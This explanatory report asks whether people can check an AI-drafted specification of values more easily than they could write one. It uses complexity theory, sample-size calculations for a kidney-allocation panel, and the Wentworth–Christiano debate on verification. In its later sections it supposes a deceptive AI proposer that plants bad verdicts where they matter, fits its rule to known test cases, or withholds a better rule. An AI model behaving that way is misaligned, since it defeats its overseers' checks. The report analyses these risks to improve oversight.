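# Is it easier to verify a proposed specification of values than to write one?

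## The question and where it comes from

A value specification is a written set of principles, or a formal rule, that states what is better, or what an AI system should do, in any case that comes up. AI companies already publish similar documents. OpenAI's "model spec" sets out how its models should behave. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes it as a list of the model's values, though he found that it mostly covers edge cases, such as how to respond to a request for something close to erotica. He expects the contents to matter much more once AI systems are a large part of the economy and the military.

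Writing a good value specification is hard, and an AI system can produce a fluent draft in seconds. One plan is therefore to let the AI write the specification and ask people only for approval. This plan assumes that people can recognise good values they could not have written down themselves, much as a student can check a proof she would never have found. In this report, the proposer is whoever or whatever writes the specification, usually an AI system, and the checker is the person or group who decides whether it is good. Generation means producing a good specification, verification means telling whether a given specification is good, and the generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between the two.

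Suppose a hospital often has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. An AI system proposes a one-page rule for deciding between any two such patients, and a panel of doctors and lay members must accept or reject it. Patients earn points for the years of life a transplant would probably add and for the years they have already waited, and the kidney goes to the patient with more points. The panel may be able to tell whether this is a good rule even though it could not have written the rule itself, perhaps because its members would never have agreed on how many points a year of waiting is worth.

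### Why people might hand over the drafting

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates the difficulty of specifying what one wants with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an artificial agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled repeatedly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Gabriel writes that a broad objective that captures everything people care about is difficult to state precisely, so in practice the agent will probably optimise a stand-in for it, and fully optimising even a stand-in that is almost right may be disastrous.

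Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about what a very powerful AI should aim at, argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a short list of values would leave most of them out. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Someone who writes ten commandments for a machine gives it, at best, rough copies V₁ to V₁₀ of the first ten components, and nothing from U₁₁ onwards. The resulting machine could keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky also says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

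He also objected that commandments only make sense to a reader who is already human and supplies the unstated background. This objection is weaker now. Alexander points out that a model able to do college-level mathematics can certainly read and interpret a set of commandments. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* similarly argues that language models have made it much easier to get values into a machine, but that choosing the values remains a difficult philosophical, political and social problem. The argument from omission does not depend on how well the machine reads, because a kidney rule whose author forgot about disabled patients is a bad rule however intelligently the hospital's computer applies it.

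Some researchers have hoped to avoid writing principles at all. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a system infers a goal from examples of behaviour instead of being given one. Gabriel observes that such methods require only that people recognise good conduct when they see it, but he doubts that this solves the problem. Somebody still has to decide which people the system should learn from and how to judge whether one agent is more moral than another. People's existing choices cannot settle these questions, because people may be mistaken.

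### Specifying a process instead of the values

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a more radical way around the drafting problem, called indirect normativity. The designers specify a process for finding the values and leave the machine to carry it out. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists this as one of his four methods for giving a machine acceptable motives, along with direct specification, in which the designers write the values down. The process might refer to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, according to the definition in Pablo's *Indirect normativity*. Bostrom wants this because people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest, as he explains in a passage reproduced in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020).

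Bostrom also proposed a principle of epistemic deference. As the EA Forum summarises it, a superintelligence is more likely than people to be right, so people should defer to its opinion wherever they can. This principle is in tension with human checking, because if the proposer is the better judge of kidney rules, a panel that overrules it will usually make matters worse. But the principle concerns only what the machine believes. A machine with accurate beliefs can still propose a rule that serves some other end, and the panel cannot find that out by deferring.

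The best-known example of indirect normativity is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He illustrates volition with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew the facts. CEV extends the idea to humankind. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if people had also come closer to their own ideals and spent longer maturing in one another's company. A machine following CEV would act only on wishes that converge when extrapolated, which is what "coherent" refers to. Coherence depends on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky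 meant the procedure as a starting point, which could rewrite or replace itself if that turned out to be what people wanted.

Yudkowsky's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a machine on complicated targets. Nobody has built anything like it, and the forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* claims that no widely accepted replacement exists. CEV is relevant here because it assumes that people's verification of values is more trustworthy than their generation of them. Yudkowsky writes that there may be light within him that he does not realise "but would acknowledge if shown". He tells readers who think humanity is too rotten to extrapolate that they are imagining an ugly outcome and recoiling from it, and that CEV draws on the part of them that recoils,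 not the part that imagined the outcome.

He does not trust it without limit. He sorts extrapolated wishes by their distance from the present person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. A panel given an afternoon and a one-page rule can check proposals at short distance, but the proposals people most need help writing may well lie further out.

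### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) worked as designed and still harmed people. He suggested that the programmers might look at the extrapolated outcome before setting the machine irrevocably in motion, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look for them. The judge would be someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would return "one bit of information, 1 or 0" and so could stop the project but not edit it. He left open whether the finished theory would require a judge. When a correspondent worried that an extrapolated majority might override a minority's rights, he pointed to the judge as protection and conceded that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things.

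He also raises the objection to the judge. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad to see slavery gone, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and a few might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He thinks a good future is certain to contain something that horrifies people in the present, so a judge with ordinary reactions may veto it. He says that he himself would not get all ten right if he were asked ten questions of the sort a Last Judge might face.

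Repeated vetoes also pose a problem, because a judge who can only say yes or no can still steer the outcome by rejecting enough proposals. If the judge says no, the programmers may try a variant. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Sixteen attempts would come to four bits, and he would be extremely reluctant to let anyone go through that many.

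The Last Judge looks at the world that the extrapolated wishes would bring about, but a kidney panel has only a page of text and must work out what the hospital would be like after ten years under the rule.

### Leike's simulated juries

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published *A proposal for importing society's values* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2023. He objects that technology companies mostly decide alone how their models should answer contested questions. Deliberative democracy offers an alternative, in which a small group of randomly selected citizens, called a mini-public, studies a question, debates it and decides. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an AI system faces millions of value questions. Leike notes that a democratic process could write a constitution for an AI but could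 not judge every example to which the constitution applies.

He therefore suggests simulating the mini-public, in four steps:

1. Collect value-laden questions, for example about how a chatbot should answer on a divisive subject.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with AI assistants to hand, and record what they say and decide.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two on the experiences and convictions that shape that person's views.
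4. When a new question arises, run a debate among simulated participants and combine their conclusions into an answer.

Leike would have AI do as much of the thinking as possible while people concentrate on the value judgements. The AI might also suggest compromises that the human participants had missed or dismissed too quickly, which makes it a proposer in a modest sense. The developers would keep checking some of the simulation's results against real people to stop it from going wrong. Leike considers the most relevant measure, and the most expensive, to be whether the simulated group reaches the decisions that an actual mini-public would.

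That check tests fidelity, so a faithful copy of a bad decision passes it. Leike lists as one drawback that a democratic process can still produce an unreasonable result. He calls the proposal a concrete step towards CEV, but it largely leaves out the extrapolation. The model represents people's present values, and when people change their minds the developers record new deliberations, so moral progress happens at human speed. Making the simulated participants cleverer would go further towards CEV, but he flags that as an unsolved problem because education tends to change people's values along with their abilities. Alexander objects more harshly, fearing that the method would tie the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025, who might not agree to let anyone update the system afterwards.

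### What exactly the hope is

The hope behind such designs is that a person checking a specification of values will accept a good one and reject a bad one, even if they could not have written a good one unaided. "Good" cannot simply mean "accepted" here, because the claim would then be true by definition. It is often taken to mean what people would approve if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better, a standard called idealised endorsement.

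This claim differs from the claim that checking is easier than writing. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks", including alignment research. Even if he is right, and the same is true of values, the kidney panel might still fail. If writing a specification is nearly impossible, checking one could be easier and still too hard for the people who have to do it. The plan needs the checker to be good enough, and a generation-verification gap does not guarantee that.

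Some researchers expect unaided checking to fall short, so they work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI work that people could not have done or fully checked on their own. TIME gave the example of a chief executive who asks GPT-4 how to maximise profits. She can probably tell whether its advice would bankrupt the company, but a more capable system's answers may be too complex for her to judge. Value specifications may become too hard to judge sooner than business plans, since a company's accounts at least show when it is bankrupt.

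### Refuting, confirming and choosing

"Checking" the kidney rule could mean any of three things, and they differ in how much they ask of the panel.

The panel might refute the rule with a single counterexample, meaning a case in which it rejects the rule's verdict on reflection. Suppose two patients have waited equally long, and one has a disability that shortens her life expectancy. She earns fewer points for years gained, so in such pairs the kidney always goes to the other patient. If the panel still finds this unjust after thinking it over, it has refuted the rule without needing to know a better one. Reflection matters because a first reaction can be wrong. Many Americans in 1800 would have offered interracial marriage as a counterexample to today's values.

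To confirm the rule, the panel must establish that it gives acceptable verdicts for every pair of patients who could come before the hospital. If the panel checks forty pairs and finds no fault, it has only failed to refute the rule, since the disabled patient may be in the forty-first pair. The panel could confirm the rule quickly if it had a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes an answer easy to check. A written proof is a certificate for a theorem, and complexity theorists define the class NP as the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates. Nobody has shown that a kidney rule can have one.

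The panel might instead receive two rules and choose the better one. It would then need to consider only the pairs of patients for which the rules give different results, which may save a lot of work. But the better rule can still be a bad one. The panel may also be unable to rank the rules if one treats long-waiting patients fairly, the other treats disabled patients fairly, and the members have no shared way to weigh one kind of fairness against the other.

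In practice the three tasks overlap. Yudkowsky could say that a veto before launch leaves humanity no worse off, so a judge in doubt can safely return a 0. The hospital has no such neutral option. Kidneys keep arriving, and if the panel rejects the page, the doctors will allocate them as they did last year, so rejecting the new rule means keeping the old one.

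## Finding an answer and checking one in complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, gives a precise account of how finding an answer differs from checking one. The textbook facts support a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from them, that checking is easier as a general rule, so they help the kidney panel less than it might expect.

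### Certificates

Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether any group of numbers from a list adds up to zero. For the list −31, −12, −7, 5, 9, 18 and 22, there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty groups to try, because each number is either in a group or out of it. Most people would need a while to find a group that works, but anyone shown −31, 9 and 22 can confirm in seconds that all three are on the list and add up to zero. Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025) uses subset sum to explain certificates, and in this example the certificate is the group −31, 9 and 22.

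The gap widens quickly as the list grows. A list of 30 numbers has 1,073,741,823 groups, but checking a proposed group takes at most 30 look-ups and 29 additions. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023), a study of how much computation the main moral theories would require, gives the same total for the salads that can be made from a bar of 30 ingredients. A diner imagining one salad a second would need about 34 years to imagine them all. Even at a billion salads a second, it would take 13 days with 50 ingredients and 36 years with 60.

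Theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself doesn't need a certificate. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Subset sum counts as one of the hardest problems in NP because a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. So if P and NP differ, no fast method for subset sum exists.

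The definition of NP requires quickly checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. If the 22 on the list becomes a 21, no group adds up to zero, and the obvious way to prove this is to check all 127 sums.

### When only the "no" has a short proof

The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", must have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is it true that no group of numbers on this list adds up to zero?" is an example, because a single group that does add up to zero proves that the answer is "no".

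Textbooks usually illustrate coNP with the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true for every setting of its variables. One setting that makes the formula false is enough to show that the answer is no. A "yes" has to hold for every setting, and a formula with 30 variables has more than a billion of them. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ too, though this is also unproved. If they do differ, some formulas that are always true have no short proof that they are.

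Some claims about all cases do have short certificates. For example, 2,021 has no factor from 2 to 42. One can confirm this by trying all 41 candidates, or by noting that 2,021 = 43 × 47 and that 43 and 47 are both prime. The second method works because a number has only one prime factorisation, so this one rules out all the candidates at once. A checker who faces a claim about all cases needs a similar fact that settles all the cases at once.

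### A rule that is right in every case

The step from these definitions to value specifications is an inference from textbook facts, and nobody has proved it as a result about values. Let R be a rule, let x be a case that the rule must decide, and let J(R, x) mean that the panel would accept R's verdict in case x on reflection. Suppose also that the panel can judge any one case quickly. The tasks of refuting a rule, confirming one and finding one then look like this:

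- Refuting R: there is a case x for which J(R, x) is false.
- Confirming R: for every case x, J(R, x) is true.
- Finding a good rule: there is a rule R such that, for every case x, J(R, x) is true.

A counterexample is a certificate that a proposed specification is wrong. Confirming that a specification is right in every case has the same form as confirming that a formula is true under every setting of its variables, so it belongs with the coNP problems. Nobody knows a short certificate for this that would work for value specifications in general. Finding a good specification means finding a rule R such that, for all cases x, R is right about x. R itself is not the kind of certificate that NP requires, because checking R is a coNP problem. Theorists place problems of this form one level above both NP and coNP, and they believe that the hardest of them are harder than anything in either class.

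On this analysis, the plan's defenders are right that checking a rule is easier than finding one. But checking is still hard, because it means showing that the rule works in every case. The comparison also rests on conjecture. If P equaled NP, computers could do all three tasks in polynomial time, and the gap would largely close.

The panel can still get certificates for parts of the claim. Suppose the rule awards *a* points for each year of life a transplant would add and *b* points for each year already waited, with *b* greater than zero. If two patients stand to gain the same number of years, the one who has waited longer always scores higher. The proof takes one line and covers every such pair. The panel can certify any property this way if it follows from the rule's formula. The claim that the panel would accept every verdict does not, because it also depends on the panel.

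The same structure appears in machine ethics when judging plans. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) sets out formal tests for whether a sequence of actions is morally permissible. Its deontological test requires only that no action in the plan be bad in itself, so a computer can check each action once. Under its do-no-harm test, any harm present at the end must remain no matter which actions are deleted from the plan, since otherwise the plan caused it. A plan with 30 actions has over a billion possible selections of actions to delete. To show that the plan fails, an objector needs only one selection whose deletion removes a harm, such as steps 4 and 11 if nobody would have died without them.

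Their utilitarian test is harder still. It requires that the agent could not have reached a better state than the one in which the plan ends. This test is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Finding the best plan belongs to the same class, so the proposer's work gives the checker no obvious advantage here. Stenseke notes that the same is true of the salad bar, where a diner can taste any one salad quickly but has to consider the others to be sure that it is the best.

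Some moral rules can also be refuted quickly. The Golden Rule, read as "do only what you would accept if someone did it to you", fails on a case that Kant raised, in which the rule forbids a judge to send a criminal to prison because the judge would not like to go to prison himself. The obvious repair is to consider the preferences of everyone affected. Stenseke calculates that with two possible actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, the repaired check takes 80 billion steps, which a computer can do in about a minute. But the calculation assumes that the computer already knows how each action would affect everyone's preferences, which it could not easily learn.

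### A sense in which finding is provably harder

The arguments so far that finding is harder than checking depend on unproved beliefs about complexity classes. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a related claim without relying on such beliefs, for tools that examine computer programs. An analyser takes a program and returns the strongest true statement it can about it. A verifier takes a program and a proposed statement about it, and answers "true" or "don't know".

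One can turn any analyser into a verifier by running it and checking whether the statement it returns implies the proposed one. If there are finitely many possible statements, one can also turn a verifier into an analyser by trying them all and keeping the strongest that passes. This requires the verifier to meet a few reasonable conditions, such as accepting anything weaker than a statement it has accepted.

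When there are infinitely many possible statements, there is no general way to build an analyser that matches a given verifier. One example is the set of statements "this program stops within *n* steps", one for each number *n*. A verifier only has to run the program for *n* steps and see whether it stops. A matching analyser would have to return the exact number of steps for every program that stops, and report that there is no such number for every program that runs forever. It would therefore have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

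There are finitely many one-page rules, so a panel that could check rules perfectly could in principle find the best one by checking every possible page. If a page holds 3,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are about 10⁴⁴³¹ pages, so in practice the panel would still need a proposer to suggest which ones to check.

### Counting the cases for the kidney rule

Suppose the hospital records 20 yes/no facts about each patient, such as whether the patient has a disability, has waited more than five years or lives more than an hour away. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patient profiles and about 550 billion pairs of different profiles. If the panel judged one pair a second without stopping, it would need about 17,400 years. At ten minutes a pair, which is closer to the time a contested medical decision should get, it would need over ten million years. Each additional fact roughly quadruples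 the number of pairs.

A computer could print the rule's verdicts on all 550 billion pairs in minutes. The scarce resource is the panel's judgement on whether each verdict is right.

If the panel assumes that the facts do not interact, it can ask about each one separately, such as whether a patient should lose points for living far away or for missing appointments. This takes 20 questions. But the assumption may fail. In Stenseke's salad bar, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 out of 10 for taste, and together they score −10. A kidney rule can go wrong in the same way. It may be fair to deduct points for living far from the hospital, since a donated kidney deteriorates on the journey, and for missing appointments, since a transplant needs careful follow-up. A patient who misses appointments because she lives three hours away then loses points twice for the same distance.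 To rule out interactions between two facts, the panel has to consider 190 pairs, and ruling out interactions among three adds 1,140 combinations.

The panel could also judge a random sample of pairs, though it would then be confirming something weaker than "right in every case". That may be enough, because the hospital does not need a perfect rule. One bad verdict in 550 billion pairs strictly refutes a rule, but any sensible panel would still adopt it. The hospital will probably never encounter a few accidental bad verdicts, but a proposer that wanted bad verdicts will have put them where they affect the hospital's decisions.

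### Wentworth and Christiano

That difference between accident and design is central to a dispute between two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, over how far people can hand work over to AI systems. Wentworth thinks the lesson people take from P and NP, that checking is easier than finding, is close to circular, because NP by definition contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. He does not dispute the conjecture that P and NP differ, although in the discussion under his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he puts the chance that they are equal at 10–15%, which he thinks is higher than most of his readers would.

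His counterexample is the halting problem, in which generation is easy but verification is hard. Writing a program that halts is trivial (a single line that prints "hello" will do), but telling whether someone else's program will halt can be impossible, since Turing showed that the problem is unsolvable in general.

Christiano replied that this matters little to someone who is delegating. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. To check it, he would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" for a heap of grains, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can send it back and ask for another. He never has to settle the hard cases, because he can reject anything whose merit is not obvious. He also thinks the intuition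 that checking is easier comes mostly from ordinary life and only partly from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch a fraud with a small fraction of the work that went into committing it.

Several people in the discussion pointed out that the halting example changes if the programmer has to show some working. Someone who knows that a program stops within 500 steps can say so, and anyone can check the claim by running the program for 500 steps, as Cousot and colleagues' verifier does. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and very hard to tell from the product alone that it is a product of two primes, but the person who did the multiplication can hand over the primes. The checker may refuse anything without such a certificate.

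Wentworth answered that the main difficulty in verification is having to be right about all possible inputs, especially when an adversary chooses them, rather than judging borderline cases. Asking for another attempt does not help much against a proposer who is trying to fool the checker, since each attempt is another chance to succeed. He thinks the everyday examples look easy because people tolerate missed errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if the penalty for overlooking an error were execution.

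Christiano said that nobody would feel competent to write one either. He agreed that checking arbitrary software for security holes is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. Finding a hole is hard, but he thought that confirming one someone else has found is usually easy, so people can use AI systems to search for flaws and then judge what they report. He asked Wentworth for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they were shown where it was.

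Wentworth was not reassured by the shortage of examples, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. He cited jury trials, which he considers notoriously unreliable, as a sign that jurors can fail to see a real hole in one side's argument even after the other side's lawyer points it out. Christiano thought researchers could do better than guess by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and by working in areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice claims to have found a security hole and nobody follows her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

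Another participant suggested separating two claims, which removes part of the disagreement. The first is that getting something right for all inputs is harder than getting it right for one. The second is that spotting an important example is harder than confirming that it is important. Both seem true, and the first matches the form of confirmation while the second matches the form of refutation. Christiano's method is good at refutation, but it does not turn a long series of refutations into a confirmation. If critics keep finding faults in the kidney rule and the hospital keeps fixing them, the panel never learns that no faults remain.

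His advice to reject anything whose merit is not obvious also has a bigger drawback for values than for sand. Another pile of sand is easy to get, whereas each rejected rule leaves the old one in force, and the rules that the panel would most like help with may be good for reasons that take time to see. A later test also helps less with values. Alice can show that a computer is insecure by breaking into it, but when a patients' group presents the disabled woman who loses to the other patient every time, the panel has to judge for itself whether that is an injustice. If its members disagree, no later event like a break-in will settle the question.

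In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth called ease of verification the main source of his disagreements with Christiano. He was guessing at Christiano's views, and not everyone who replied thought he had them right. To show that checking can be hard, Wentworth said that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He argued that manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. For example, a chair, desk and screen may together hold the neck at a slightly awkward angle, so that it aches hours later with no obvious cause.

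Critics replied that they can tell whether a chair is comfortable, a bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder works, though they could not make any of these things. One of them added that "verification is easy" and "verification is easier than generation" are different claims, and that Wentworth had attacked the first while Christiano was defending the second. Wentworth explained in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that a single property is enough to block delegation if people need it to survive and cannot easily verify it, so his case does not need most properties to be hard to check. For a specification of values, that property could plausibly be correctness in the cases that nobody thought to check.

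### Choosing a refrigerator

The discussion under the same post included the example of a shopper who wants to know which refrigerator is best by her own long-term values. She cannot write a formula that is true exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one, because neither what she says she wants nor what she usually buys is the same as her long-term values. If an AI system proved that a particular refrigerator was best, she could check every step of the proof and still be unable to tell whether its premises described her values correctly.

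A participant in the discussion argued that choosing a refrigerator should not be classed as a problem outside NP, because it is not a problem in the complexity theorist's sense at all. Counting the settings that make a logical formula true is probably outside NP, but there is a slow method for doing it, which is to try every setting and keep a tally. Nobody can describe a computation, fast or slow, that picks the refrigerator. If somebody could write down a formula that scored refrigerators and was quick to calculate, the task would be easy, since the shopper could score each one in the shop and buy the one with the highest score. She has no such formula, and more computing power would not give her one.

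The analysis of the kidney rule has the same weakness. It treated J(R, x), the panel's judgement on reflection, as something a computer could evaluate, but nobody has written that judgement down as a test. If somebody did, the hospital would hardly need a rule, because for each pair of patients it could run the test on both possible verdicts and follow one that passed. Finding a rule would then be hard only if the rule also had to be short or simple, like a page of points. So the formal claim that finding is harder than checking fits best where someone has already done the most difficult part of the drafting by writing the test.

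A real panel is more like a test that people can consult but cannot write down. For such a test, one part of the analysis holds without any conjecture about P and NP. If the panel's answer on one pair of patients gave no information about its answer on any other, a single rejected pair would refute the rule, but confirming it would require checking all 550 billion pairs, because the panel might reject any pair it had skipped. Actual panels are more predictable, because someone who objects to one verdict usually objects to similar ones. The number of judgements the panel needs to make therefore depends on how well its answers in some cases predict its answers in the rest.

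## How many judgements checking takes, compared with learning

Complexity theory counts computing steps, but the hospital is short of judgements. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples a learner needs, counts judgements instead. It also requires only that a rule rarely be wrong in the cases that come up, not that it be right in every case. Suppose the hospital draws pairs of patients at random from those it sees, and the panel decides each pair. A rule's error rate is the share of such pairs on which its verdict differs from the panel's considered verdict. The panel can use its verdicts to test a rule that an AI system has proposed or to work out a rule of its own.

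### Testing a rule and learning one

Suppose the proposed rule has an error rate of at least *e*. One random pair then fails to expose it with probability at most 1 − e, and *m* random pairs all fail to expose it with probability at most (1 − e)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−em), where exp is the exponential function. The panel wants this probability to be no more than *d*, the risk of approving a bad rule that it is prepared to run. The number of pairs it has to judge is therefore

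m = (1/e) ln(1/d),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To rule out an error rate of 1% with a 5% risk of being fooled, the panel needs 100 × ln 20, or about 300 pairs. It approves the rule only if all of them match.

To learn a rule instead, the panel starts with a list of *N* candidates, judges *m* pairs and picks any candidate that agrees with all its verdicts. Each bad candidate survives with probability at most exp(−em), but now there may be nearly *N* of them, so the chance that at least one survives can be as high as N × exp(−em). Keeping this below *d* takes

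m = (1/e)(ln N + ln(1/d))

judgements. If a candidate rule gives each of the 20 facts about a patient a whole number of points from 0 to 31, there are 32²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. The panel then needs about 7,230 judged pairs, 24 times as many as for the test. At ten minutes a pair, testing takes 50 hours and learning takes 30 working weeks.

The advantage of testing grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are all 10⁴⁴³¹ possible one-page texts, the same formula gives about a million judgements for learning, while testing still takes 300 because its formula does not include *N*. The learning formula gives an upper bound on the number of judgements needed, so a clever learner may need fewer. The figure of 300 applies regardless of who wrote the rule or how they arrived at it.

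These numbers depend on three assumptions, all of which favour the plan: some candidate matches the panel in every case, the hospital draws its pairs at random after the proposer has fixed the rule, and the panel never makes a mistake.

### Rare errors and leaked tests

An error rate of 1% may be tolerable in a hospital that decides 500 pairs a year, since it means about five bad verdicts. An AI system that answered 100 million questions a day under a specification with the same error rate would give a million bad answers a day. To rule out an error rate above one in a million, the checker needs about 3 million judgements, or 57 years of nonstop work at ten minutes each. Learning to the same standard would take about 72 million judgements.

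An error rate also counts a trivial mistake the same as a terrible one. A rule that fails on one pair in 10,000 passes the 300-pair test 97% of the time, even if each failure kills someone. The panel could instead test the kinds of pair it worries about, but then it has to guess where the bad verdicts are.

The panel should choose its 300 pairs after the proposer has written the rule, because a proposer that knows the pairs can write a rule that is right about those and arbitrary about the rest. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, a paper on checking claims about a model's average score, note that developers have been known to fit their models to a biased evaluation set. Their methods assume that the test data is collected after training ends and that the developer doesn't change the model after that. For the same reason, the panel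 needs fresh pairs if a proposer revises a rejected rule and resubmits it.

Fixing the questions in advance can greatly reduce the data needed. Many learning algorithms ask a long series of questions about their data, each depending on the previous answers, and an algorithm that keeps reusing the same data ends up overfitting it. According to Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, the best methods need a number of samples that grows roughly as √k when the algorithm asks *k* such questions. They propose that the learner publish its result and all the answers it received as a certificate. Anyone can then check the whole series against one batch of their own data, and because the questions can no longer change, the batch has to grow only as log k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and ln k is about 14.

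A second hospital with older patients could check a published analysis this way on its own patients. A result that passes on a user's data is very likely one the algorithm could legitimately have produced from that data, whatever data the learner had. Passing does not show that the algorithm was a good one to run.

### When the panel makes slips

People do not always give the same answer to the same question twice. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel's answer flips at random 15% of the time. A perfect rule then disagrees with the panel on 15% of pairs, and a rule with a 1% error rate disagrees on 0.99 × 15% + 0.01 × 85% = 15.7%. The panel has to tell these two percentages apart. In a sample of *m* pairs the observed share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(0.15 × 0.85 / m). For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the gap of 0.007 must be 3.29 times as large as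 that (twice 1.645, using the normal approximation). This gives

m ≈ (3.29 × 0.357 / 0.007)² ≈ 28,000,

over ninety times as many judgements as a perfect panel would need.

Learning also takes more judgements, but the increase is much smaller. Only the pairs on which two candidates differ help to choose between them, and on those the panel sides with the right candidate 85% of the time. If the panel chooses the candidate that disagrees with it least often, the probability that a particular bad candidate does at least as well as the right one is at most exp(−0.286em), where 0.286 is 1 − 2√(0.15 × 0.85). About 25,000 judged pairs are enough to learn one of the 2¹⁰⁰ points rules. So if the panel judges each pair once, testing a single proposal takes slightly more judgements than learning a rule from scratch.

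The panel can recover most of the advantage by rejudging the pairs where it disagreed with the rule. Suppose it judges 360 pairs once, disagrees with a perfect rule on about 54, and judges each of those pairs 15 more times. It rejects the rule if, on any pair, most of the 15 new judgements disagree with the rule. A perfect rule then fails about 3% of the time, a rule with a 1% error rate passes about 5% of the time, and the test takes roughly 1,200 judgements.

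Choosing between two rules takes even fewer judgements. If one of them is exactly right, a computer can find pairs on which they differ, and the panel can judge five of these and choose the rule that matches most of its judgements. The panel will pick the wrong rule less than 3% of the time.

These estimates assume that the slips are independent, as if the members forgot each pair before seeing it again. Members who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, so judging the pair again adds little information. The panel also needs to know its own flip rate very precisely. If the rate could be anywhere between 14% and 16%, judging each pair once can't distinguish a perfect rule from one with a 1% error rate, however many pairs the panel judges. No sample size helps with mistakes that the panel makes every time. If its members consistently undervalue disabled patients, a rule that does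 the same will pass.

### When no rule on the list is right

Probably no one-page rule reproduces a panel's considered verdicts on all 550 billion pairs, so requiring 300 matches out of 300 is the wrong test. A rule that errs on one pair in 200 would fail it 78% of the time, even though it may be the best rule anyone could fit on a page.

The panel could instead measure the rule's error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, 74,000 judged pairs are enough to estimate one rule's error rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. To learn a rule whose error rate is within one point of the best of the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the panel needs estimates this accurate for all the candidates at once, which takes about 1.5 million pairs by the same inequality.

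However, a rule's error rate doesn't show how the rule compares with the best one available, as *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out. When a rule is wrong 15% of the time, the panel's verdicts might be so irregular that no page does better than 14%, or there might be a page that is wrong only 2% of the time. If the panel only wants to improve on last year's practice, it can just compare the new rule with the old one. But a proposer with aims of its own could then offer a mediocre rule that beats the old one and withhold a much better rule.

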